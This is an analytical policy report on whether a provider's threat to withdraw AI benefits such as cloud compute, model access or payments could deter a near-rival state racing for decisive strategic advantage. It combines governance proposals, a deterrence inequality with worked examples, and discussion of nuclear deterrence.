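# Whether losing AI benefits can deter a state racing for decisive strategic advantage

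## The offer, the threat and the states they are aimed at

Under several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), a state or coalition that leads in AI (the provider) would give other states computing power, money or access to advanced AI models. In return, the recipients would accept limits on the AI they build themselves. The provider would warn that it will end these benefits for any recipient that breaks the limits. This report calls that warning the threat of withdrawal.

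The trade matters most if AI becomes transformative, meaning capable enough to change the economic and military balance between states. A government that expects this may also expect the first state to get there to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the leader could impose its preferred outcomes on every rival and keep doing so. Such a government has a strong reason to race. Even if the fear of losing model access or a yearly payment would restrain a small state with no AI industry, it might not restrain this government, and much of the writing on the subject is about small states.

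### What a provider would supply, and what it could take back

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sorts the possible benefits into three groups: the resources used to build AI, access to finished AI systems, and a share of the money AI earns. A provider could take back benefits in some groups much more easily than in others.

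Of the resources on the list, computing power ("compute") matters most here, because training and running advanced models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. A provider could supply it through the cloud, keeping the chips in data centres it controls while the recipient uses them over the internet. The provider can then grant, adjust or withdraw access at will. If it ships the chips instead, it can stop new deliveries, but the recipient keeps the chips it already has. Controls built into future chips might change this, but Dennis and colleagues warn that their feasibility still needs substantial research. The provider cannot take back other resources on the list, such as training for engineers or details of how developers train their models, once the recipient has them.

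People usually access finished AI systems through an application such as ChatGPT or through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's machines. The developer can cut off this access at any time, and can do so country by country. In January 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude were all unavailable in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus and Syria. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with suitable hardware can then copy and run the model, and nobody can recall the copies.

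The money for cash transfers could come from company profits, from taxes on those profits, or from a multilateral fund that holds shares in AI companies and pays out the dividends. Recipients may prefer cash to the other benefits because they can spend it on anything. This is a problem for the provider, because they could spend it on a domestic AI programme. Ending the transfers would stop future payments but would not recover money already paid.

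The threat of withdrawal covers only benefits that the provider can stop supplying, such as cloud computing, model access through an API and future payments. A state that already has the chips, model weights or know-how can break the agreement and keep them.

### Deterring, compelling, rewarding and denying

Deterring a state means persuading it not to do something it has not yet done. Defense Priorities (2025), a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, distinguishes two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial convinces an adversary that the attempt would fail, while deterrence by punishment convinces it that the harm from the response, such as sanctions or retaliatory airstrikes, would outweigh whatever it gained. The threat to withdraw AI benefits is deterrence by punishment, because a state that resumed the forbidden development might well succeed but would lose its benefits.

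The threat to withdraw AI benefits works only on a state that already receives them. The provider must then keep supplying them for as long as the recipient complies, whereas a government that threatens airstrikes does not have to carry them out while the threat works. The recipient must also believe that the benefits will continue if it complies. Without this assurance, the threat fails, because a government that expects the provider to cut it off anyway loses nothing extra by cheating.

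Compelling a state means getting it to stop something it has already begun. This is usually harder than deterring it, because the government must publicly give up something it already has. States near the frontier have AI programmes under way, so a provider that wants one of them to halt is trying to compel it. The threat of withdrawing AI benefits could begin to deter only after the halt. It would then have to deter a breakout, which is a secret or open return to the forbidden development.

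A provider that only rewards a state for good behaviour makes no threat, but the reward can become the basis for one over time. A cloud contract may be a reward when the two governments sign it, but five years later, once ministries, hospitals and companies rely on it, the provider may be able to threaten to withdraw it.

Physically denying a state the means to build advanced AI does not depend on changing anyone's mind. Export controls on advanced AI chips, which the United States maintains with help from allies including Japan and the Netherlands, can slow a programme whatever its government wants. But if a provider stops selling chips to a state that has broken an agreement, it both punishes that state and slows its programme. If the state then built less, an observer could not easily tell whether its rulers had changed their minds or had run short of chips. Only a change of mind would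 count as deterrence by punishment, so chip restrictions are difficult to use as evidence for or against it.

### Where the idea comes from

In his December 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations, President Eisenhower offered to promote the peaceful uses of atomic energy while containing its dangers. Cullen O'Keefe (2024) adapts this bargain to AI in *Chips for Peace*. He proposes that the United States and its democratic allies form the core of an agreement with three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems, within their own borders. They would share its benefits, especially with states that would otherwise get little. They would also coordinate to keep non-members from developing or acquiring high-risk systems. International inspectors and other members would check compliance, and a member that failed to comply could be expelled,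 which would cut it off from frontier AI hardware and software.

The coalition's leverage comes from the supply chain for chips. O'Keefe wrote in 2024 that the United States and its allies contributed more than 90 percent of the chain's total value. The Taiwanese firm TSMC made 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch firm ASML was the world's only producer of the extreme ultraviolet lithography tools needed to make them. Control over chips would support the agreement much as control over highly enriched uranium supports the nuclear agreement. O'Keefe concedes that the analogy is imperfect, because AI chips have a far wider range of harmless uses. This difference strengthens the threat of withdrawal, because a state may one day be unable to run most of its economy without advanced chips, as it now can without enriched uranium.

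*Chips for Peace* proposes fairly light conditions for membership. A member may keep developing frontier AI if its systems meet common safety standards, which are narrowly drawn to prevent global catastrophes, and the benefits compensate it for the burden of meeting them. O'Keefe still sees a danger that a recipient could defect and leave with shared compute and model weights, so he wants benefits that empower the recipient but are robust to its defection. He also thinks the scheme works best where private companies do most of the frontier development and governments can be trusted to regulate them in good faith. Common rules would be harder to apply to governments that develop such systems themselves or regulate a national champion leniently for security reasons, and a racing state is very likely to do one or the other.

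The GovAI report discusses *Chips for Peace* as one possible "grand bargain" and adds an argument more directly about racing. States race partly because losing looks so damaging. Dennis and colleagues reason that if a provider credibly promised a share of the gains to states behind the frontier, such a state might do better by cutting its own AI investment and taking the share than by competing in a winner-takes-all race that it might lose. They also warn, based on formal models of AI competition, that some forms of sharing could make the race worse. Giving technology to a lagging state narrows the gap and raises its chance of winning, which may draw it into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

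Neither text says much about how the bargain would look to a serious rival. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, considers such a rival in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He describes an "entente strategy", a name taken from the title of a then forthcoming paper at the research organisation RAND. A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to achieve military superiority (the stick) and offer AI's benefits to a widening group of countries in exchange for their support (the carrot). As more countries joined, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated and eventually be better off accepting the same terms as everyone else. They would "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits" and to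 avoid fighting a superior foe.

In this plan, the rival comes to the bargain last, after the coalition has outbuilt it. By then much of the pressure on the rival would come from the coalition's military superiority, and it is hard to say how much the benefits would add. The plan is also not deterrence in the strict sense, since the rival has to abandon a competition it is already in. The awkward period comes earlier, when the rival can see the coalition pulling ahead and still has some chance of catching up. Amodei calls the strategy his current guess and expects it to be very difficult to carry out.

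Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, supports the strategy and sets out a much longer list of demands that it might place on Beijing. China would receive AI-enhanced civilian goods and services only if it stopped its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. The democracies would then use AI to defeat Chinese censorship, so that citizens could build a movement for democratic reform. This plan depends on the democracies holding a monopoly over the most powerful AI. It also depends on the Communist Party accepting benefits from a coalition that has announced a plan to end its rule, which seems doubtful however large the benefits.

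### The leader, the near rival and the dependent state

These proposals place states in three different positions. The leader builds the most capable systems and, alone or with its allies, controls much of what others would need to build them. In both *Chips for Peace* and the entente strategy, the United States is the leader and the core of the providing coalition. No one can threaten to cut it off from models it makes itself. It is still somewhat exposed to threats to its supplies, because its developers rely on chip factories in Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, but the proposals count both allies as part of the coalition.

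A dependent state uses AI that others have built and has no realistic prospect of reaching the frontier alone. Most of the detailed thinking about benefits concerns states like this. O'Keefe directs his benefits above all to the Global South, and suggests letting recipients choose from subsidised access to frontier models, help tailoring them to local needs, dedicated capacity for running them, support for domestic expertise, or cash. Two of the three motives for sharing in the GovAI report (economic growth and technological self-determination) centre on low- and middle-income countries. The United States has already pledged $100 million through its Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI to widen access and build capacity in developing countries, and China's Global AI Governance Initiative includes support for AI infrastructure there.

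The threat of withdrawal ought to be strongest against a dependent state, which could not easily replace what it lost. But roughly a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access, as Dennis and colleagues note, and a country loses little when it is cut off from a service that few of its people can use. A recipient that loses one provider may also find another, since China offers technology too, and on looser terms in O'Keefe's view. Governments can foresee that a provider that suddenly reneged could leave them more vulnerable than if they had never accepted its help, so some will prefer benefits that build up their own industry, which a provider usually cannot take back. The larger limitation is that a dependent state was not going to win the race anyway, so deterring it from building frontier AI prevents something that was unlikely to happen.

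A near rival has the companies, the engineers and enough chips to compete at or close to the frontier. In January 2025 Dennis and colleagues counted the United States and China as the main frontier states, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates also pursuing frontier capabilities. They discuss sharing with a competitor only briefly, suggesting that the United States might offer competing states restricted and conditional benefits if it gained an extremely dominant position. The offer would be meant to reassure those states that their fundamental economic and security interests would be safe. Dennis and colleagues add that such a programme would pose greater political and security challenges than sharing with other states. O'Keefe leaves open whether an agreement should admit non-democracies, and observes that China is trying to build an independent semiconductor industry.

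A near rival is the most important state to deter and also the hardest to deter this way. It has its own models, so it would lose less than a dependent state if the provider cut it off. It also has some chance of winning the race, so it would give up more by complying. The provider, meanwhile, has the most to fear from strengthening it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude already excluded China at the start of 2025, so a provider that wanted to threaten Beijing with the loss of such services would first have to supply them.

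## The condition under which the threat deters

Whether the threat of withdrawal stops a near rival depends on how its leaders weigh the benefits they would lose against what they might gain by racing. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1982), in *Deterrence and Perception*, describes deterrence in general as such a comparison. The weight of the punishment in that comparison depends on how severe and how likely the target thinks it would be.

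For the threat to withdraw AI benefits, the comparison needs seven quantities:

- B is the value of the benefits that the provider could stop supplying.
- q is the chance that the provider detects the racing and responds by withdrawing the benefits.
- p is the chance that the state wins the race.
- W is the value of winning.
- L is the value of racing and losing, which is usually negative.
- C is the cost of racing, which the state pays whether it wins or loses.
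- R is the state's position if it abstains from racing, leaving the benefits aside.

A state that complies has its position and its benefits, which together are worth R + B. A state that races gets W with probability p and L with probability 1 − p, and pays C. It keeps the benefits only if it escapes punishment, which adds (1 − q)B. Complying is therefore better when R + B is larger than pW + (1 − p)L − C + (1 − q)B. Rearranging the terms gives the condition under which the threat deters:

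qB > pW + (1 − p)L − C − R

The left side is the benefits the state expects to lose if it races. The right side is what it expects to gain by racing instead of abstaining. If the right side is negative, the state has no reason to race, so the provider does not need the threat.

All of these numbers are beliefs of the state's leaders. If they think a provider would probably miss a secret training run or ignore it, q is low, even if the provider is sure that it would discover the run and cut off the offender. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that states in its model of racing and pausing act on the stakes they perceive, which may differ from the actual stakes.

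The probability of winning, p, is the chance that a state builds transformative AI first and then turns its lead into a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the second step may be less likely than it seems. Leaders who see a 40 percent chance of finishing first, and a 50 percent chance of then turning that lead into a decisive strategic advantage, should put p at 0.2.

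L need not be negative either. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a race in which the state that comes second still gets a positive payoff, because it can adopt the technology once its rival has developed it. Leaders who expect the winner to dominate everyone else would put L much lower and W much higher.

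C covers the money and engineers that the race takes from other uses. It also has to cover the leaders' fear of a catastrophe, such as losing control of the system they build. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats these separately. In its model, the winner's payoff is the prize times the probability that the AI is aligned (pursues the goals its developers intended), minus the loss from a global catastrophe times the probability that it is not, minus the investment. Putting both into C is simpler, but then C should include only the risk that the state adds by racing, because the state cannot escape a risk by abstaining if a rival will run it anyway.

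### A worked example

Suppose B = 10, q = 0.8, W = 200, L = −20, C = 5 and R = 0. The units are arbitrary. Winning is worth twenty times as much as the benefits, and the expected loss from withdrawal is 0.8 × 10 = 8.

If the leaders put their chance of winning at 10 percent, the expected net gain from racing is 20 from victory, minus 18 from defeat, minus the cost of 5, which comes to −3. The state would not race even if the provider offered it nothing, so the threat is unnecessary. At 20 percent, the net gain is 40 − 16 − 5 = 19, more than twice the expected loss of 8, so the state races. At 15 percent, the net gain is 8, equal to the expected loss.

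Without the benefits, this state would race if its leaders put their chance of winning above about 11 percent. The benefits raise that threshold to 15 percent. The threat therefore changes the decision only if the leaders' estimate falls between the two, a band less than four percentage points wide. The band's width is qB/(W − L), here 8/220, so it doubles if the provider doubles the benefits and halves if the gap between winning and losing doubles.

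Making the threat more credible would not help much at 20 percent. Even if the leaders were certain of punishment, they would expect to lose 10 and gain 19. To deter them with q still at 0.8, the provider would have to offer benefits worth almost 24. These figures also slightly overstate the threat's deterrent effect, because they count the lost benefits in full even if the state wins, when it would have the most capable AI in the world and little need for anyone else's.

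Fear of the technology can have a much larger effect. Suppose the leaders who see a 20 percent chance of winning also believe that racing adds a 5 percent chance of a disaster in which they would lose 400. This adds 20 to C and turns the net gain of 19 into a loss of 1, so they would abstain even if offered no benefits. Abraham and colleagues reach a similar general result, that states tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk, and that cooperation becomes more stable when it does not. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that shared risks from misuse, misalignment or proliferation could create conditions for cooperation. A provider that wants a near rival to hold back might therefore achieve more by persuading it of the danger than by offering it more benefits.

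The closest published equivalent of the inequality is more optimistic. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, ask when two powers would keep an agreement that limits AI development. They value continued cooperation at 1 and losing a race at 0. If winning is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, a state expects to gain by defecting only if it puts its chance of winning above 74 percent. The deterrent in this model is that the other side will start racing too, which reduces the defector's chance of winning; no provider withdraws benefits.

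Most of the gap between 74 percent and 15 percent comes from the value of winning. In the worked example, complying leaves the state 30 points better off than losing, and winning leaves it 220 points better off. That makes winning worth about 7.3 on Aarne and Petrie's scale, and with the same 10 percent risk of catastrophe, their threshold also falls to about 15 percent. They regard 1.5 as a reasonable balance between states that care little for further gains and states that value additional territory and resources in proportion to their size. For the second kind, they put the value of winning somewhere between 2 and 10. They acknowledge that their result is very sensitive to this value and that defection becomes extremely tempting at 2 or above unless the risk of catastrophe is also higher. A government that already believes in decisive strategic advantage is unlikely to value winning at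 close to 1.5.

### When a rival keeps racing

So far R has been 0, so a state loses nothing by staying out of the race. This assumption is reasonable if every serious competitor also stays out. If a rival keeps racing, the state that abstains may lose security and influence year after year. Suppose its leaders put this loss at 15, so that R = −15. At a 10 percent chance of winning, the net gain from racing rises from −3 to −3 + 15 = 12. This exceeds the expected loss of 8, so the state races even though its prospects in the race have not improved.

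| Leaders' estimate of the chance of winning | Net gain from racing if R = 0 | Net gain from racing if R = −15 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −14 | 1 |
| 10% | −3 | 12 |
| 12% | 1.4 | 16.4 |
| 15% | 8 | 23 |
| 20% | 19 | 34 |

The threat deters leaders whose net gain is above 0 but below 8. When R = 0, it deters those who estimate their chance at 12 percent. When R = −15, it deters those who estimate it at 5 percent, but every leader in the table with an estimate of 10 percent or higher still races.

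In the worst case, the leaders believe that abstaining hands victory to the rival. R is then as bad as L, and the right side of the inequality becomes p(W − L) − C. With the other numbers unchanged, the state races if it thinks its chance of winning is above about 6 percent. A worse L now makes racing more attractive, whereas it makes racing less attractive when the state can avoid defeat by staying out.

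In Roussel and colleagues' model, a rival's behaviour can greatly affect whether a state does better to pause or to race. Their preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, concerns a moratorium on artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. Two states each choose to pause or to race, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. For evenly matched states in a winner-take-all race with little technological uncertainty, a state whose rival pauses does better to pause too once it considers catastrophe about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. That threshold rises to almost 9 times if the rival races.

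*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, similarly separates the two situations. In its model, if the rival pauses and catastrophe is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is enough to make pausing the best choice. The fear of losing doesn't affect this threshold, because neither side can lose to a rival that has stopped. If the rival builds, however, building is the best response. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls this a trust dilemma, in which both sides would prefer to stop, but only if each can trust the other to stop too.

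This is a problem for any plan in which the provider keeps developing advanced AI while offering others benefits for abstaining, because the provider may itself be the rival that makes abstaining unsafe. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure countries that fear it would use its AI systems to dominate them, such as by making credible commitments to respect their sovereignty. If they believed such commitments, R would rise and the same benefits would deter more. In the example, raising R from −15 to 0 does almost twice as much to deter as the whole threat, which is worth 8.

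### What the leaders have to believe

For the threat to make the difference, the leaders of a state that would otherwise race have to believe five things:

- The benefits are valuable to them and hard to replace. Otherwise B is small.
- The provider would probably detect a breakout and would then actually withdraw the benefits. Otherwise q is small.
- The withdrawal would come in time. The inequality has no term for time, so a withdrawal that arrives after the race is over has to count as no withdrawal at all.
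- The provider will keep supplying the benefits if they comply.
- Abstaining is safe, either because rivals have also stopped or because a rival's victory would be tolerable. Otherwise R is low.

The economist Thomas Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966) states two requirements for any threat. The threatening side must know what its adversary values, and the adversary must believe that it will escape the harm if it complies.

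A strong belief cannot always make up for a weak one. If B is close to zero, the product is close to zero even when q is very high. A low enough R can outweigh the first four beliefs even if they are all firmly held.

### Do leaders make such calculations?

A commenter on the LessWrong post objects that "actual decision-makers don't make decisions with utilitarian math". Political scientists have argued over a more careful version of this objection for decades. Lebow and Stein (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory*, say theories of deterrence generally assume that a government that might start a conflict is rational in pursuing its goals, takes risks to maximise its gains and faces no domestic constraints. They argue that empirical studies contradict these assumptions. In their account, such governments are relatively uncommon, and leaders sometimes calculate as the theories expect but then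 act differently.

In *The Art of Commitment*, another chapter of the same book, Schelling concludes that a threat cannot work on someone who cannot hear it, understand it or control himself. He recalls British and American diplomats trying to warn Mohammad Mossadegh, the Iranian prime minister in the early 1950s, that his dispute with the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company could irreparably damage his country. The diplomats were apparently unsure whether he understood them.

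Jervis's cases are more common and probably more relevant. The leaders in them weigh consequences, but the side making the threat misjudges how they view those consequences. When Theodore Roosevelt warned that he would send troops to Cuba if the factions fighting there raided American property, both factions thought intervention would help them, so they began harassing Americans. Similarly, a government that wants to protect its own AI companies from foreign competition might welcome the loss of foreign models. In the 1960s, American officials worked hard to make their threats against North Vietnam credible, but overlooked that the North valued reunification enough to accept the threatened war.

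In other cases, the side making the threat misjudged the target's alternative. Japan in 1941 and China in 1950 both expected that acting would lead to some kind of war. They fought anyway because they thought holding back would drastically erode the positions they had established. American leaders did not understand this and assumed their superior power was enough to deter. They thought R was tolerable, but Japan and China thought it was very low. Jervis finds that states defending the status quo often make this mistake. They suppose the adversary is tempted by gains when it mainly fears losses.

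*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental evidence of a similar pattern. In each round, two players choose between safe and unsafe development. A safe move costs 1 and takes the player one step forward, while an unsafe move costs nothing and takes the player one and a half steps. The prize for winning the race is 100, compared with 4 for a single round. After the fifth round, the game has a 20 percent chance of ending each time. The paper reports that falling behind drives unsafe choices, although p alone might suggest the opposite, because a player who is behind has less chance of winning. But these players could not leave the race, and unsafe moves were their way to catch up, so the experiment is better evidence of how a lagging state would race than of whether it would abstain.

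The inequality can account for all of this because it does not assume that leaders actually calculate. Leaders who feel that they must not come second behave like leaders who put R very low. The terms stand for what leaders believe, so they already include misperceptions. Domestic pressures and private interests can also change the values of the terms, since leaders may care about things that do not benefit their country. For example, the same LessWrong commenter suggests that an ageing ruler might hope superintelligence would let him live more or less forever.

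Achen and Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, defend rational deterrence theory against its critics. They find the generalisations from case studies impressive as historical insights, but deny that studies of crises show that the theory fails. Crises are also an unrepresentative sample, because a government that never seriously considers a challenge leaves little evidence for historians.

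If an analyst can choose the values after the event, the inequality fits any decision and predicts nothing. The analyst therefore needs evidence of what the leaders believed beforehand, such as their budgets, their internal assessments and the risks they had already accepted. The inequality also does not describe leaders who ignore consequences altogether, but the provider's threat to withdraw benefits would not deter them either.

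Misperception can also work in the provider's favour. In the 1930s, British officials overestimated the damage from each ton of bombs by a factor of 25, and their fear of German air attack restrained them far more than German capabilities justified. A government could exaggerate its dependence on foreign AI, or underrate its own chance of winning, and hold back from a race it might have won. But a provider cannot count on such errors. In the worked example, the threat changes the outcome only if the leaders' estimate of p falls within a band of less than four percentage points, and no intelligence service is likely to know a foreign government's estimate that precisely.

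## Winner-take-all beliefs

A near rival's willingness to race depends heavily on whether its leaders expect the winner to dominate everyone else. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends on what counts as a decisive strategic advantage. Nick Bostrom defined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A participant in Katja Grace's online reading group on the book, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), paraphrased his definition as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest use a newer definition from a forthcoming manuscript by Coates, in which a state has a decisive strategic advantage if it can get the results it wants through every lever of power and can stay in that position permanently.

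Coates explicitly defines the advantage as lasting. Bostrom's definition may imply this too, since domination could require safety from future attacks as well as existing ones, according to the EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage*. According to the entry, domination may also require much more than the power to threaten destruction, and what it requires changes over time. Technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Similarly, AI that could defeat every army of 2026 might not be enough against a rival that has had several more years to build its own AI.

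### Leads that fall short

A country whose companies sell most of the world's AI gains money and some influence, but this commercial lead cannot make a nuclear-armed rival give up a territorial claim. If AI spreads gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the country may not gain much military advantage either. Katzke and Futerman expect that other states could then keep rough military parity by developing AI themselves and using it across their economies.

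Even a very large military lead can be temporary. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. One participant in Grace's reading group thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and quickly building more. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory and army, and most of its manufacturing, to Germany. It might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. A third suggested that a government with even odds of supremacy or destruction would probably not take the gamble.

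To gain a decisive strategic advantage, a state that arrives first must also turn its new system into military power before others build their own. Policymakers may overlook this step. According to *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an opinion essay in The Cairo Review from around mid-2025, American officials believe that the country whose company first reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, will have such an advantage.

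### How AI might produce a decisive lead

According to the argument that AI could produce a decisive strategic advantage, progress speeds up if AI systems take over designing better AI systems, and a state that is slightly ahead pulls further away. That state uses its superior AI to develop new weapons and eventually finds a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of mere months could be decisive in a rapid "intelligence explosion", because months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. In Grace's reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability could make a lead decisive, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as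 exceptional, since a project with a billion-dollar budget that became 1,000 times more productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and governments could confiscate its assets. This is less reassuring when the project belongs to a major power, which starts with a far larger budget and an army to protect it.

Grace also argued that until a project's AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which is therefore improving quickly too. A project could still pull away later, but it would start with competitors close behind.

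For the winner to take all, its lead must also last. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes the claim that AI development may reach a "phase change", after which the leader can consolidate its advantage indefinitely. Katzke and Futerman give reasons to doubt this. If the leader pulls away gradually, its rivals can see what is coming and copy the technology or interfere. If it pulls away quickly, they can try to steal the model weights, much as Soviet spies stole key information from the Manhattan Project. The Cairo Review essay adds that the Chinese company DeepSeek released advanced models in late 2024 and early 2025 despite American export controls. This is evidence that rivals could follow closely at that stage, but it remains uncertain whether they could do so once AI was conducting most AI research.

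### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

A weaker nuclear power can still destroy its enemy's cities. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that this threat limits how far even a state with much better technology can impose its political will on others. AI would have to remove most of this threat to give a state a decisive strategic advantage over such a power.

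Aschenbrenner expects the military advantage to be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Patell and Guest cite him and Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) for the claim that powerful AI controlled by one country might disrupt nuclear deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* describes one way this could happen. AI could analyse intelligence well enough to locate an opponent's warheads, missiles and submarines, which would make a preventive strike more feasible and reduce the risk of retaliation.

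*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, a June 2026 AI Frontiers article, focuses on cost. It suggests that by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. A country with a lead in AI could then quickly build what it needed to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces, while a country with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures in time. On this account, the advantage comes from large construction projects, so rivals would probably notice many of them and have some time to respond.

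Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani doubt that any leader could be confident enough to strike. If an attack destroyed 95 percent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal, the remaining 5 percent could still do vast damage to the United States, according to the interview summary *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*. Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, points out in her own summary that a state cannot test a first strike on the real target.

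Destroying an entire arsenal requires extremely reliable strikes. If an attacker has to destroy 100 weapons and each strike independently has a 99 percent chance of success, the chance that all 100 succeed is only about 37 percent. If each strike has a 99.9 percent chance, the chance that all succeed rises to about 90 percent, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of retaliation.

This calculation does not apply to an attack that disables the whole arsenal at once. Rodriguez describes cyberattacks as perhaps the most plausible way to do this, because a bunker 700 metres underground may withstand bombs while the networks connecting leaders to their weapons remain vulnerable. Even then, some states have systems designed to retaliate after losing their command networks, as the Soviet Union did with its "dead hand".

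Patell and Guest report that Coates considers a decisive strategic advantage unlikely for technical reasons. Citing Coates, Mitre and colleagues, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani, they say that many demanding conditions would have to hold before the expected harm from retaliation became tolerable. The defender can also improve its forces. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) suggests that the United States could probably always keep the ability to respond by constantly innovating, although strategic defence systems generally take a very long time to change. If AI sped up finding weaknesses much more than fixing them, the defender could fall behind.

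The objections make a successful disarming strike look unlikely. They should weigh more heavily with a leader considering such a strike than with one who fears it, because the attacker needs to be almost certain that it will work, while the potential victim may find even a 10 percent chance of success intolerable. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, expects countries that fear such a strike to adopt high-risk strategies to preserve their ability to threaten a nuclear strike.

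Governments may also disagree about how large the danger is. AI is much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, and assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) therefore predicts that different parties will reach different conclusions about its effect on the balance of power. A government may race because it fears a decisive strategic advantage that its rival could never have achieved.

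### Hope of dominance and fear of being dominated

A government may race because it hopes to dominate others or because it fears that they will dominate it. In the inequality from the previous section, hope raises W, the value of winning, while fear lowers R, the state's position if it abstains, provided that a rival is still racing.

Suppose a government wants nothing from winning except safety, so W = 0. It expects to lose 100 if a rival wins, whether or not it races, so L and R are both −100. Its chance of winning is 20 percent and racing costs 5. It expects to gain 0 − 80 − 5 + 100 = 15 by racing. If the provider would withdraw benefits with probability 0.8, as before, the benefits would need to be worth almost 19 to deter this government.

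But if the government knew that all its rivals had stopped racing, R would rise to 0. Racing would then leave it 5 worse off, even if it were certain to win, so it would abstain even with no AI benefits to lose. The hopeful government in the earlier example gained 19 by racing even though R was 0, because it wanted the prize itself.

A government that races in the hope of gaining a decisive strategic advantage could in principle be persuaded to stop by a large enough offer of benefits. Benefits are worth less to a government that races because it fears a rival will gain that advantage, since it would remain in danger after accepting them. They are worth even less if the rival provides them, because a rival that gained the advantage could withdraw them when the recipient could no longer respond.

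A promise to respect the recipient's sovereignty would address the fear more directly, but it is hard to make credible. Patell and Guest call it "trampling" when the United States uses its advantage to threaten another country's survival. They identify two obstacles to convincing a rival that this will not happen. First, a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today might look trivial once it could dominate everyone. Second, US intentions could change, either because new leaders take office or because existing leaders become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach.

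They model the second obstacle by assuming that a restrained government has some probability of turning aggressive after it makes its promise. Its rival should accept this risk only if that probability is no greater than the loss from a preventive war divided by the loss from being trampled. If being trampled would be 20 times as bad as war, the rival should accept at most a 5 percent chance. Racing usually involves much smaller losses than war, so a fearful government might start to race at a considerably lower level of suspicion.

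Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is uncertain. It may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States will gain one, or that the United States would use it to dominate others. The rival may also expect the advantage to be temporary, so the promise would have to hold only until it catches up. Each doubt reduces the reassurance the rival needs.

### Whether both sides would rather stop

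Katzke and Futerman argue that fear is a reason to cooperate. They grant the assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that states are well-informed and mainly want to survive. They derive three dangers from these assumptions. Rivals would have reason to attack the leading project before it succeeded. The project might lose control of its system, which is more likely because a decisive lead would require very rapid progress. Even a controlled system would give a few people overwhelming power inside their own country, which could end liberal democracy in the United States.

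If these dangers are serious, each side should prefer a world in which nobody builds superintelligence to one in which it wins the race. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting trust dilemma with the following payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

If the rival holds back, the state's payoff is 10 if it also holds back and 2 if it races. If the rival races, the state's payoff is 1 if it races and 0 if it holds back. The state should therefore hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the rival will too. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could support an agreement even if it were far from perfect.

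A threat to withdraw benefits would make a state somewhat more willing to hold back in this game. Suppose holding back earns a benefit worth 0.5, which racing forfeits. The state would then hold back if it saw at least about a 6 percent chance that its rival would do the same, instead of 11 percent. Benefits could therefore make up for a small lack of trust, but not if the stakes were much larger than the benefits. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake.

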